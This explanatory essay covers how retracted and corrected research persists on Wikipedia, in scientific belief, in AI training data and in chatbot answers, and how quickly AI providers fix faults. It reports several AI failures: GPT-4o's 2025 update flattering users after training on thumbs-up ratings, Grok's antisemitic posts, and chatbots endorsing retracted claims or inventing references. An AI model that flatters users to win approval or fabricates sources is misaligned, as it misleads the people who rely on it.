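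Of the 1,181 citations, 845 (71.6%) needed repair. Editors had added 608 of these before the retraction and 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction in the text. By the end of the study, editors had removed 464 of the 845 and added warnings to 103. The remaining 278, about a third, were uncorrected. Editors had corrected 83 citations before the retraction, so these never misled readers about a retracted paper, and the study leaves them out of its timing analysis.

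For the other 762 citations, the median time to correction was 1,344 days, or almost 3.7 years. Almost all of that was the time the retraction took to propagate, and the papers had already taken a median of 5.3 years to be retracted. Medians don't add up exactly, but a reader could easily have waited most of a decade after publication for a correction.

The median delay was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. Retracted papers were most overrepresented on Wikipedia in the health sciences, where it cited 2.2% of retracted papers and 0.64% of unretracted ones.

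Wikipedia articles that cite a retracted paper without noting the retraction had received more than 250 million views by October 2024. The faulty claims must have been read far less often, because many visitors never read the relevant sentence. But search engines and developers of language models also use Wikipedia's text, so claims can spread in ways that page views don't measure.

Shi and colleagues used a survival model to look for features associated with faster correction.

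| Feature | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| RetractionBot had flagged the citation | 2.34 |
| The retracted paper was open access | 1.68 |
| The paper had more academic citations (per standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.85 |

Editors corrected flagged citations at 2.34 times the rate of otherwise similar unflagged ones. They took longer to correct citations to papers with more academic citations, perhaps because they hesitate to challenge an authoritative source. The number of people who had edited a page made no significant difference to how quickly editors corrected its citations.

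The study was observational, so none of these associations proves a cause. The model adjusts for a page's number of references and editors, among other things, but not for the calendar year. If editors became more alert to retractions during the years when RetractionBot was active, the bot's estimated effect would be too large. The estimate could also be too small, because editors may have fixed the easy cases before the bot reached them, leaving it to flag the harder ones.

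Open-access papers are easier for volunteers to check, which could explain their faster correction. But they may be newer on average, and the model doesn't adjust for publication year. A heavily cited paper may support a central claim in an article, so removing it means rewriting several paragraphs. That would slow the correction even if editors had no particular respect for the paper.

An experiment could measure the bot's effect directly, for example by flagging a random half of the citations several months before the rest. The flags might not help, since DeVito and colleagues' emails also seemed likely to help but had no measurable effect on later citations. A flag on Wikipedia has a practical advantage over those emails, because an editor who sees it can correct the page immediately.

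## Why errors outlast their corrections

The idea that science corrects itself is much older than the data on retractions. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) used it to justify learning from experiments. He argued that when an experiment misleads, "the further application of the same method must correct the error". Many commentators, even sympathetic ones, rejected this argument. *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (Mayo, 2005) defends it by reading it as a claim about severe tests, which would very probably have exposed any error. Peirce thought little of accepting a claim just because nothing has turned up against it, which he called the "pooh-pooh argument". A paper that has gone ten years without criticism may be sound, or nobody may have checked it.

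In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton described "organized skepticism", a shared norm that scientists suspend judgment and test every belief against evidence and logic. He considered this a duty of institutions as well as a rule of method, so correction depends on whether scientists and journals actually do the checking.

### How often anyone checks

Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, argued that errors in science often go uncorrected. A published discovery can be true or false, and a later replication can get the right answer, get the wrong one or never happen. Ioannidis roughly estimated how common each combination was in psychology.

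| Discovery | Correct replication | Wrong replication | No replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | At most 1% | Far below 1% | 43% |
| False | At most 1% | 2% | 53% |

Science corrects itself only when a correct replication follows a false discovery, which happens in at most 1% of cases. An earlier calculation by Pashler and Harris estimates how many discoveries are false. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their studies detect 35% of the true ones, and 5% of the false ones pass by chance, they get 35 true discoveries and 45 false ones, so 56% of the discoveries are false. Replications cover about three percentage points of that, leaving about 53% of discoveries false and unreplicated.

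The share of discoveries that are false depends heavily on how many of the hypotheses are true, which nobody knows. With 200 true hypotheses instead of 100, only 36% of the discoveries would be false, so Ioannidis gives a range of 30% to 95% for false discoveries that nobody has challenged. There was better evidence that replications were scarce. A search of 100 leading psychology journals since 1900 had found that about 1% of papers were replications, and fewer than half of those came from entirely separate teams. Psychologists have run many more replications since 2012, so the table describes the field as it was then.

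Incentives help to explain the scarcity. Scientists often lose confidence in their own findings but rarely report it, according to an LSE blog post (2021). Correcting old work takes time away from new work, and universities often judge researchers by how much they publish. Editors have a similar reason not to act on complaints, because the journal bears the burden of a retraction while most of the benefit goes to readers elsewhere. These incentives probably explain much of the decision stage, which neither of the formal models below covers. They can't explain everything, because journals with much the same incentives acted at very different speeds on the University of Maryland's letters about a single researcher.

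Romero (2016), in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, simulated scientific communities that replicate studies and pool the results. Whether a community reached the right answer depended on how it was organised as well as on its statistics. Bruner and Holman, in *Self-Correction in Science*, object that self-correction is still possible if scientists value the truth and keep developing better methods of inference. This claim is weaker than Peirce's because it doesn't rely on repeating the same method. Vazire and Holcombe (2021) propose judging each field by signs that outsiders can verify, such as how openly its researchers share their work. This seems the most useful way to settle the argument, because science is too broad to be judged self-correcting or not as a whole.

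### How selective publication turns a false claim into a fact

Even frequent testing may not expose an error if the contrary results stay unpublished. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models this. Researchers test one claim repeatedly, and each test supports the claim with probability α if it is false and fails to support it with probability β if it is true. Journals publish every positive result but only a fraction ρ of the negative ones. Readers start with a degree of belief q that the claim is true and update it by Bayes' rule after each published result, without allowing for the missing ones. Testing stops when q rises high enough for the field to accept the claim as fact or falls low enough to reject it.

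The updating rule is simplest in terms of odds, q ÷ (1 − q). Each published result adds a fixed amount to their logarithm:

$$\ln\frac{q_k}{1-q_k} = \ln\frac{q_{k-1}}{1-q_{k-1}} + \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{1-\beta}{\alpha} & \text{if result } k \text{ is positive} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{\beta}{1-\alpha} & \text{if result } k \text{ is negative} \end{cases}$$

Nissen and colleagues illustrate the model with a false claim that readers initially think is 10% likely to be true, with α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = ½. Suppose the field accepts a claim above 95% and rejects it below 5%. One possible run follows.

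| Published result | Odds that the claim is true | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Positive | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Negative | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Positive | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Positive | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Negative | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Positive | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Positive | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| Positive | 81 to 4 | 95.3% |

In this run, the field accepts a false claim after eight papers. With these thresholds, it accepts the claim in about seven of every eight runs. Of every 100 tests, journals publish all 20 positive results but only eight of the 80 negative ones. About 71% of published results are therefore positive, although 80% of the tests went against the claim. If journals published every negative result, the field would accept the claim in less than 1% of runs.

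The readers wrongly treat the published papers as a fair sample. A reader who knew that journals published only a tenth of negative results would give each of the two negative papers much more weight, and after the same eight papers would put the claim's chance of being true at under 3%.

Whether new research helps or hurts depends on ρ. Setting the average change in log odds for a false claim to zero gives the critical value

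$$\rho^* = \frac{\alpha \,\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}}$$

which is about 0.40 in this example. If journals publish a smaller share of negative results than that, each new paper on average strengthens belief in the false claim. Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim then doesn't help, and Nissen and colleagues found that it can even make false acceptance more likely. True claims are safe by comparison, because the field nearly always accepts them.

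A study of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration found that negative results were published as negative at a rate close to ρ = 0.1. Companies and researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, they had published three as negative and five as positive.

Results become less reliable when researchers test many outcomes and report the one that worked. *(Part 2) Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2013) gives the example of a study that tests 20 possible benefits of hormone replacement therapy and reports the one with a significant difference. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but the chance of at least one false positive across all 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Readers who assume the 5% rate applies to the reported result give the paper far too much weight.

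Nissen and colleagues' model leaves out some ways a field can correct a false claim it has accepted. Journals may become more willing to publish a negative result once it contradicts what most people believe, and adding this to the model greatly reduced how often false claims were accepted. A false claim may also start to conflict with other findings. Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusions to modest claims that a field settles with one or two dozen studies, and exclude heavily studied questions such as whether smoking causes cancer.

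Within those limits, the model explains how an error can go undetected for decades without any fraud or carelessness. Every paper in the run above could be an honest report of a properly conducted test, so a reader would have no faulty paper to report and a journal would have nothing to retract. For the same reason, the model can't explain why a journal is slow to act on a complaint or why people keep citing a paper after it is retracted.

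### How a false claim outruns its retraction

*The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, 2020) models what happens after someone has shown a claim to be false, which is where Nissen's model stops. It assumes that people are completely open-minded and examines whether a false belief can still survive. Memon and colleagues tested the model against citation data.

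In the simulation, each of N people either has never heard the claim, believes it, or knows about its retraction. At the start one person believes the claim, and one person learns of the retraction either then or some rounds later. In each round, a randomly chosen person meets one of their contacts. A believer always convinces someone who hasn't heard the claim. Someone who knows about the retraction always corrects a believer but says nothing to a person who hasn't heard the claim, because a retraction interests only people who know the claim.

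Let U be the number who haven't heard the claim, F the number who believe it and R the number who know about the retraction. If everyone can meet everyone else, the rules imply that the expected change in believers per round is

$$\Delta F = \frac{2F\,(U-R)}{N(N-1)}$$

A false belief keeps spreading until more people know about the retraction than have never heard the claim. In simulations that introduced the retraction at the very start, the false belief still reached about 40% of a group of ten and 90% of a group of 1,000.

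If people never stop talking about the claim, the retraction eventually reaches every believer. But people lose interest in old news, so LaCroix and colleagues also ran the model with a limit on how many rounds each person keeps sharing what they have learned. Some believers then never hear about the retraction and keep their false belief permanently. In a group of 100, a limit of 400 rounds gave much the same result as no limit. With 200 or 300 rounds, some false beliefs persisted. With 75 or 100, the claim spread but the retraction didn't spread at all, and with 25, neither spread.

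#### Timing and source

An early retraction can fail in this model because few people believe the claim yet, so someone who knows about the retraction rarely meets one of them. In a group of 100 people, if one believes the claim and one knows about the retraction, the chance that they meet in a given round is 1 in 4,950. If the other 99 all believe the claim, the chance that the retraction spreads in a given round is 1 in 50. With a sharing limit of 200 rounds, later retractions left fewer people with a false belief at the end. However, delay also tends to increase the number of people who believe the claim at some point.

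Retractions worked better when they came from the person who had introduced the claim, because they could spread along the same paths the claim had taken. This held in networks of tight cliques with a few links between them, and in networks where a few people had most of the connections. When the group was split into two camps with very few links between them, a retraction that didn't start in the same camp as the claim left more false beliefs in place. LaCroix and colleagues saw little effect from milder separation and couldn't explain why.

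That result may help explain why failed replications have so little effect on citations, since the replications often appear in a different journal from the original. The original journal does publish retraction notices, but many authors copy references from other papers without ever visiting the journal. The RetractoBot survey fits this account, because four-fifths of the authors who answered had not known about the retractions.

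The model has no journals or search engines that can reach everybody at once, and its simulated scientists drop a belief as soon as they hear it is false. Real scientists sometimes keep citing their own retracted papers, which also adds to their citation counts. LaCroix and colleagues therefore treat the results as hypotheses to test. Their main practical suggestion is that journals and search engines keep displaying a retraction long after people stop discussing it. Memon and colleagues add that little-known papers need this most, since few people will pass on the news. They also suggest that a notice might spread further if it explained why the retraction matters to the field.

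All of this concerns propagation. The modeller chooses the delay before the retraction, so the model can't explain why journals take two years or twenty to retract a paper.

### People who know about the correction

Some people keep using false information after they receive a correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a standard experiment from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet was empty. Participants then answered questions such as why there was so much smoke. Many still blamed the paint or the gas, even though they could recall the correction when asked.

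Experiments of this kind usually compare three groups: people who never saw the false information, people who saw it without a correction, and people who saw both. The difference between the second and third groups measures the effect of the correction, and the difference between the first and third measures how much influence the false information still has after it.

Two meta-analyses disagree about how much influence false information retains after a correction. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Corrections reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, a large effect, but left a gap of 0.75 to 1.06 compared with people who had never seen the false information. *A Meta-analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants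 and found a remaining correlation of only 0.05, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The two analyses drew on different sets of experiments, so the average evidently depends heavily on the task and topic. Both found that corrections help but don't completely undo the damage. Corrections very rarely backfire by strengthening the false belief.

The effect also appears with retracted research. Greitemeyer (2014), in *Article retracted, but the message lives on*, had people read about a study and then told some of them that its data were fabricated. Those who were told believed the finding less than readers who weren't, but more than people who had never read about it.

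Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information, as in the network model. They worked less well when that source was credible, when people had seen the claim several times, and when the correction came later. The last finding differs from the network model's result on delay. Both could be true, since waiting might help a retraction reach more people but make it less convincing to each of them.

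The continued influence effect applies to authors who knew about a retraction and still relied on the paper, and perhaps to doctors or members of the public who remember a striking result better than its withdrawal. It can't account for authors who never heard about the retraction, who seem to be the majority. Most of the experiments tested people soon after they read a made-up story, and a scientist who has built a project on a finding may be harder to persuade than they were.

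A correction works better if it replaces the false explanation with another one. In the warehouse experiments, participants blamed the paint and gas less often when a later message gave evidence of arson. A bare retraction notice withdraws a finding without replacing it. Retraction with republication provides a replacement, so it may change more minds where the underlying science is sound.

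## Retracted and corrected texts inside AI models

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, which gradually adjusts the model's billions of weights. The finished model holds patterns learned from papers rather than the papers themselves, so no one can delete a false sentence from it as an editor could from Wikipedia. A claim from a retracted trial may be mixed in with everything else the model learned about the drug.

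Corrections often don't reach a model during training. Training datasets tend to hold a paper as it first appeared, sometimes from copies the journal doesn't control. The retraction notice is usually a separate document, and publishers label such notices in very different ways, as the researcher Caitlin Bakker explains in MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). A model trained on both documents may not connect the notice with the paper's findings. Training data also ends at a cutoff date, and a typical retraction comes about two years after publication, so many faulty papers from the last years before the cutoff have not been retracted by then. Models can also learn a retracted claim from other sources, such as Wikipedia, where Shi and colleagues found that corrections typically took years.

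### Corrected errors in training datasets

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* describes Sébastien Gracia's search of four public datasets for texts that an official body had since corrected or withdrawn. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which develops the study's measurement instrument, and so has a commercial interest in finding that such errors are common. But Gracia registered the methods and expected results in advance and reported six failed quality checks and several wrong predictions. Claude, an AI model, did all the reading and classification, and a law student reviewed only a few examples.

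peS2o is a dataset of scientific papers for training language models. Gracia searched it for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022, matching them by title and year, and got 12,651 matches. The matching method failed its first check, with only 25 of 30 matches correct. Gracia kept the method and checked 150 new matches, of which 145 were correct. That gives an estimate of about 12,200 retracted papers in the dataset, about a third of the papers Gracia searched for. In health and biology the share was almost half. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction.

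Not all of these papers contain false findings. The notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matches, but plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A model trained on a plagiarised paper may not have learned anything false from it.

The European Union corrects its laws through corrigenda, separate notices that state what the text should have said. In EurlexResources, a dataset of EU law, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) were still uncorrected. Gracia found no corrigenda in the files checked, so a figure close to 100% is expected and mostly reflects one decision about what to collect. The search could test only 70% of the corrections, and its first version failed its check, with 24 of 30 cases correct. After Gracia changed the rule, the search got 30 of 30 correct on a fresh sample.

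Many corrigenda fix trivial slips, but in a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a law. Excluding changes of scope, the most debatable category, leaves 20. One French text required certain records to be kept for at least one year, while the corrected law requires two.

Errors also survive in ordinary web pages. Gracia searched FineWeb-2, a large web dataset, for 1,764 errors and confirmed copies of at least 124 (7%), including 113 on sites outside the EU's own. Gracia used this minimum count after two attempts to estimate the true rate had failed their checks. A similar search for errors in Internet standards found 60 of 2,321 still in circulation, but only two under a stricter rule about dates.

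### Whether models repeat the errors

Gracia then asked five models, without giving them documents to consult, 59 questions about EU laws whose answers differ between the original and corrected texts. The models committed to one version in 127 of 295 answers, and 57 of those (45%, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 60%) gave the erroneous one. Larger models did no better. The test had no comparison questions about passages that were never corrected, so it doesn't measure how well the models knew these laws in general.

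Next, the models saw both versions of each passage and had to choose the current one. They chose correctly 53% of the time, which is about chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each version carried a date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, those four were correct 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, was correct 65% of the time. This test was easy because the prompt identified one version as coming from a corrigendum, but the results suggest that the larger models had mainly lacked information about which text was current.

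The study doesn't show that the wrong answers came from the datasets it measured. They could have come from copies elsewhere, or from guessing. Gracia compared a legal language model, trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources, with the general model it was built from, and predicted that the legal model would favour the erroneous wording at least five percentage points more often. The legal model favoured that wording in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

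### Asking chatbots about retracted papers

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested GPT-4o mini on 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections or other known problems. The team gave the model each paper's title and abstract 30 times and asked it to assess the paper's quality. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received an average score between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

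The team also took 61 claims from the retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical breaches, and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. Some supported a claim about the earliest known cheetah species, although the only fossil of that species was a forgery and the paper had been withdrawn in 2012. The answers were more cautious about Covid-19, consistently casting doubt on three claims about ivermectin, face masks and vaccination.

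GPT-4o mini's training cutoff explains few of these failures, since only eight of the 217 papers drew their first serious public criticism after it. However, the model was asked to rate the papers' quality, not whether they had been retracted, so it might have had the information without using it.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models with no web access whether 161 prominent papers had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' estimated cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three recognised the same 14 retractions. Chance would have produced about one such agreement at most, so the models had evidently learned something about those retractions. Their explanations for the retractions were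 usually wrong.

Given the titles and abstracts of unretracted papers, the models wrongly classified them as retracted in only 28 of almost 49,000 answers (0.06%). But most of their warnings about ordinary papers would still be false, because so few papers are retracted. At the rate Venturini and colleagues found for 2021, about 120 of every 100,000 papers might be retracted. A model that recognised 15% of those would flag 18, along with about 57 unretracted papers. The detection rate would probably be below 15%, because ordinary retractions get far less publicity than the ones Thelwall chose.

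Chatbots are much more likely to mistake a sound paper for a retracted one when its author is notorious. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list included 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his unretracted papers, and papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, compared with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on the author's reputation.

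#### Tools that can search

Many chatbots now look things up while answering, so they don't have to rely on what they learned in training. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most cited retracted papers and five of the most recent. For each paper, they asked each tool to give an overview of its topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, say whether it was retracted and explain why.

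| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers cited without warning in the overview or list (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools built for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them rely on databases that are rarely updated, which is plausible but untested. A tool could also score well in the last column by failing to find the retracted paper.

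Judging a model only by how often it cites retracted work can be misleading. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about stem-cell research that each pointed to one of 93 retracted papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on a retracted paper and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them. DeepSeek would have looked the safest by that measure because it used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

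ChatGPT-4o's 62% is far better than the result for GPT-4o mini, which never mentioned retractions, but the tasks were very different. Yao and colleagues asked which study had reached a certain conclusion, so the model had to identify a particular paper. Someone who asks whether a treatment works may never learn which papers the answer is based on.

All these tests on retracted papers used models from 2025 or earlier, which the leading companies have since replaced. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) gives a more recent example. Asked in October 2026 for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, ChatGPT called a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. A single answer can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the problem hadn't disappeared.

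### Checking for retractions when the model answers

The repair with the most evidence behind it changes the documents a model receives and leaves its weights unchanged. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches an index of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt before the model answers. If the index records retractions, the software can exclude retracted papers or attach a warning to them.

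In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web searches and Retraction Watch. In a second test on the same papers in August, it cited five. This was a large improvement, but nobody retested the other tools, and Consensus's answers vary a lot. When Labenbacher and colleagues asked it the same question twice, the two answers received different marks a quarter of the time.

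Retraction databases are incomplete because people have to maintain them by hand, but their data on older retractions are good. The free index OpenAlex had flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's random sample, all retracted at least two years earlier. A tool that misses such papers probably isn't using the freely available data.

A retraction label in an AI tool's index doesn't always reach the reader. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, tried several AI research assistants on a little-known retracted paper. Undermind mentioned the retraction because the word "retracted" appeared in the title it had on file. In an earlier test, its record of another paper lacked the word, and it gave no warning. Scite's assistant and Primo Research Assistant summarised retracted papers without a warning even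 when the papers were flagged in their own indexes. Tay's tests were informal and used one paper at a time.

Tay also uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. ChatGPT and Gemini, running on 2025 models, summarised it without mentioning the stamp. Tay suggests that software look up the paper's DOI in a retraction database, which would also catch old PDFs with no stamp.

Developers have to choose between hiding retracted papers and labelling them. Scopus AI hides them, which prevents accidental use but can leave a person who asks about the paper unaware that it was retracted. Labenbacher and colleagues accept either approach for research tools but prefer labels for general chatbots, since people may have good reasons to ask about a retracted study. Neither approach covers the many systematic reviews that used retracted trials but have no notice of their own.

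AI systems that do research on their own need these checks too. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that such systems could test thousands of hypotheses before anyone corrects the papers they started from, and proposes scoring the systems on whether they recognise retracted evidence. Chauhan also estimates that searching, writing and automated review together exaggerate positive findings by a factor of 2.18. This figure is illustrative, because it is the product of three assumed multipliers (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) rather than a measurement of a real system.

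### Changing the training data or the model

Developers could instead remove retracted papers from their training data, or label them there. Gracia recommends adding a field to each document that points to its correction, but tested labels only in prompts. Thelwall's study also suggests that models can use a label in the text they are given. Three papers in its comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and models given the full text detected this in eight of nine cases. It remains untested whether models would use a label from their training data months later, when someone asks about the finding without naming the paper. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same papers, one with labels and one without.

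Removing the papers is simpler, but it leaves every other text that repeats their claims. Some of these are papers that never cite the original, like those Schneider and colleagues found for one fraudulent trial.

Retraining a model on newer data gives it more retraction notices to learn from, but that alone seems unlikely to be enough. The models in Thelwall's 2026 study had training cutoffs well after the retractions, which were among the most publicised in science, and still missed more than 80% of them.

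Model editing changes selected weights to alter a particular fact, while unlearning trains the model further to suppress what it learned from certain texts. Labenbacher and colleagues state that nobody can remove retracted information from a trained model, and recommend checking the answers instead. They didn't test this claim, and it is probably too broad, because Meng and colleagues had already developed a way to locate and edit some factual associations in 2022. None of the studies of retracted papers described above tried either method, so there is no success rate to compare with Consensus's fall from 18 citations to five.

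Retractions would be awkward for both methods. Editing works best when a new fact replaces an old one, such as a change of prime minister. A retraction usually leaves the question open, so the model would have to learn that the evidence for a claim has gone, not that the claim is false. Anyone editing the model would also have to find the conclusions that other papers drew from the retracted one. If a later trial showed that the original claim was right, someone would have to change the model again, whereas a retrieval tool would only need a new entry in its index.

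## How quickly AI providers find and fix faults

The provider of a hosted model can often replace a faulty version within a day or so of deciding to. Most of the delay comes earlier, while the company is working out whether anything is wrong. In several cases that companies have described in detail, users complained weeks before engineers found the cause.

### Faults with known dates

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday had seen that the model wasn't behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring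 the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

Anthropic's Claude models had three faults at once in August and September 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first to 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. This fault affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes removed the most likely next word from the options the model was choosing between.

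Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code, the company's programming tool, noticeably worse in spring 2026. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Later that month, it tried to save users money by clearing old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every step, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. In April, a new instruction limited the model to 25 words between actions, which hurt its coding.

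All six of Anthropic's faults reduced the quality of answers. In a more harmful case, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025. *Elon Musk's AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok's 'Horrific' Antisemitic Posts* reports that xAI blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok susceptible to the content of other users' posts.

| Fault | Introduced | First user reports | Company recognised a problem | Fixed | Time to fix |
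|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April | Rollback 28–29 April | 4 to 5 days |
| Grok antisemitic posts | July 2025 | Unclear | Within 16 hours | After 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Late August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Claude stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Unclear | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
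| Claude word-selection bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Unclear | By 4 September | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude Code reduced reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Soon afterwards | By 7 April | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Unclear | By 10 April | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code word limit | 16 April 2026 | Unclear | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |

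The dates of several first reports are unclear because people complained that Claude had got worse without knowing which of the faults they had run into.

The two longest delays had different causes. Anthropic had reduced the reasoning in Claude Code on purpose and announced the change inside the product, so nobody had to discover it. Users soon said the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company restored the old default after 34 days. Nearly all of that time was spent deciding what to do. The misrouted requests went undiagnosed for weeks because hardly anyone could have recognised them.

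The GPT-4o figure, like the figures for papers, depends on when the delay is measured from. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. If that counts as noticing the fault, OpenAI had detected it before release, and the whole delay came from deciding what to do. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the company's leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Since those emails came before the April update, the version that OpenAI restored may have had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI quickly noticed the sudden change for the worse but may have taken much longer to notice the underlying tendency.

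Fixes didn't always reach users immediately. Anthropic began rolling out its fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September, but didn't finish on its own services and Google Cloud until 16 September. On Amazon's cloud service, where the fault had affected far fewer requests, the rollout was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

The same fault shows how many requests can be affected in the last few days before a fix. It misrouted about 0.8% of requests for 24 days and a larger share for the next six. Anthropic gives only the peak share for those six days, but if traffic was constant and the average was above 3.2%, four times the earlier share, more than half of the misrouted requests came after 29 August. In that case, finding and fixing the fault by that date would have prevented most of them.

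### Outages

Companies detect some faults within minutes. When a model fails to answer at all, the server records an error, and software can count errors automatically. Anthropic's public status page gives start and end times for many such failures, including those in *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) and in two notices titled *Elevated errors for multiple models* (August 2026 and September 2026).

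| Date | Errors began (UTC) | Minutes until first public notice | Minutes until errors ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2026 | 17:23 | 6 | 117 |
| 24 August 2026 | 04:50 | 16 | 166 |
| 22 September 2026 | 00:50 | 7 | 80 |

In the June outage, about 10% of requests failed, and Anthropic announced the problem in six minutes. In 2025 the company took weeks to trace a fault that affected 16% of requests in its worst hour. The earlier fault was harder to detect because a misrouted request still produced an answer, and a server records a poor answer as a success. The three outages in the table aren't a representative sample, but the way they were selected can't explain a difference as large as that between minutes and weeks.

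Repairs can fail even when everyone can see the fault. At 18:00 on 16 June, Anthropic announced that it had put a fix in place, but one model, Opus 4.8, kept producing errors for another 80 minutes.

### Why testing didn't catch the faults

None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations of its GPT-4o update specifically measured sycophancy. The update's results on general tests of behaviour looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and the group seemed to like it.

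This test was a poor way to catch flattery, because people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour agreeable answers. Training had therefore pushed the model towards answers that users rated highly, and OpenAI then used similar ratings to help decide whether the model was safe to release. Including more users in the A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

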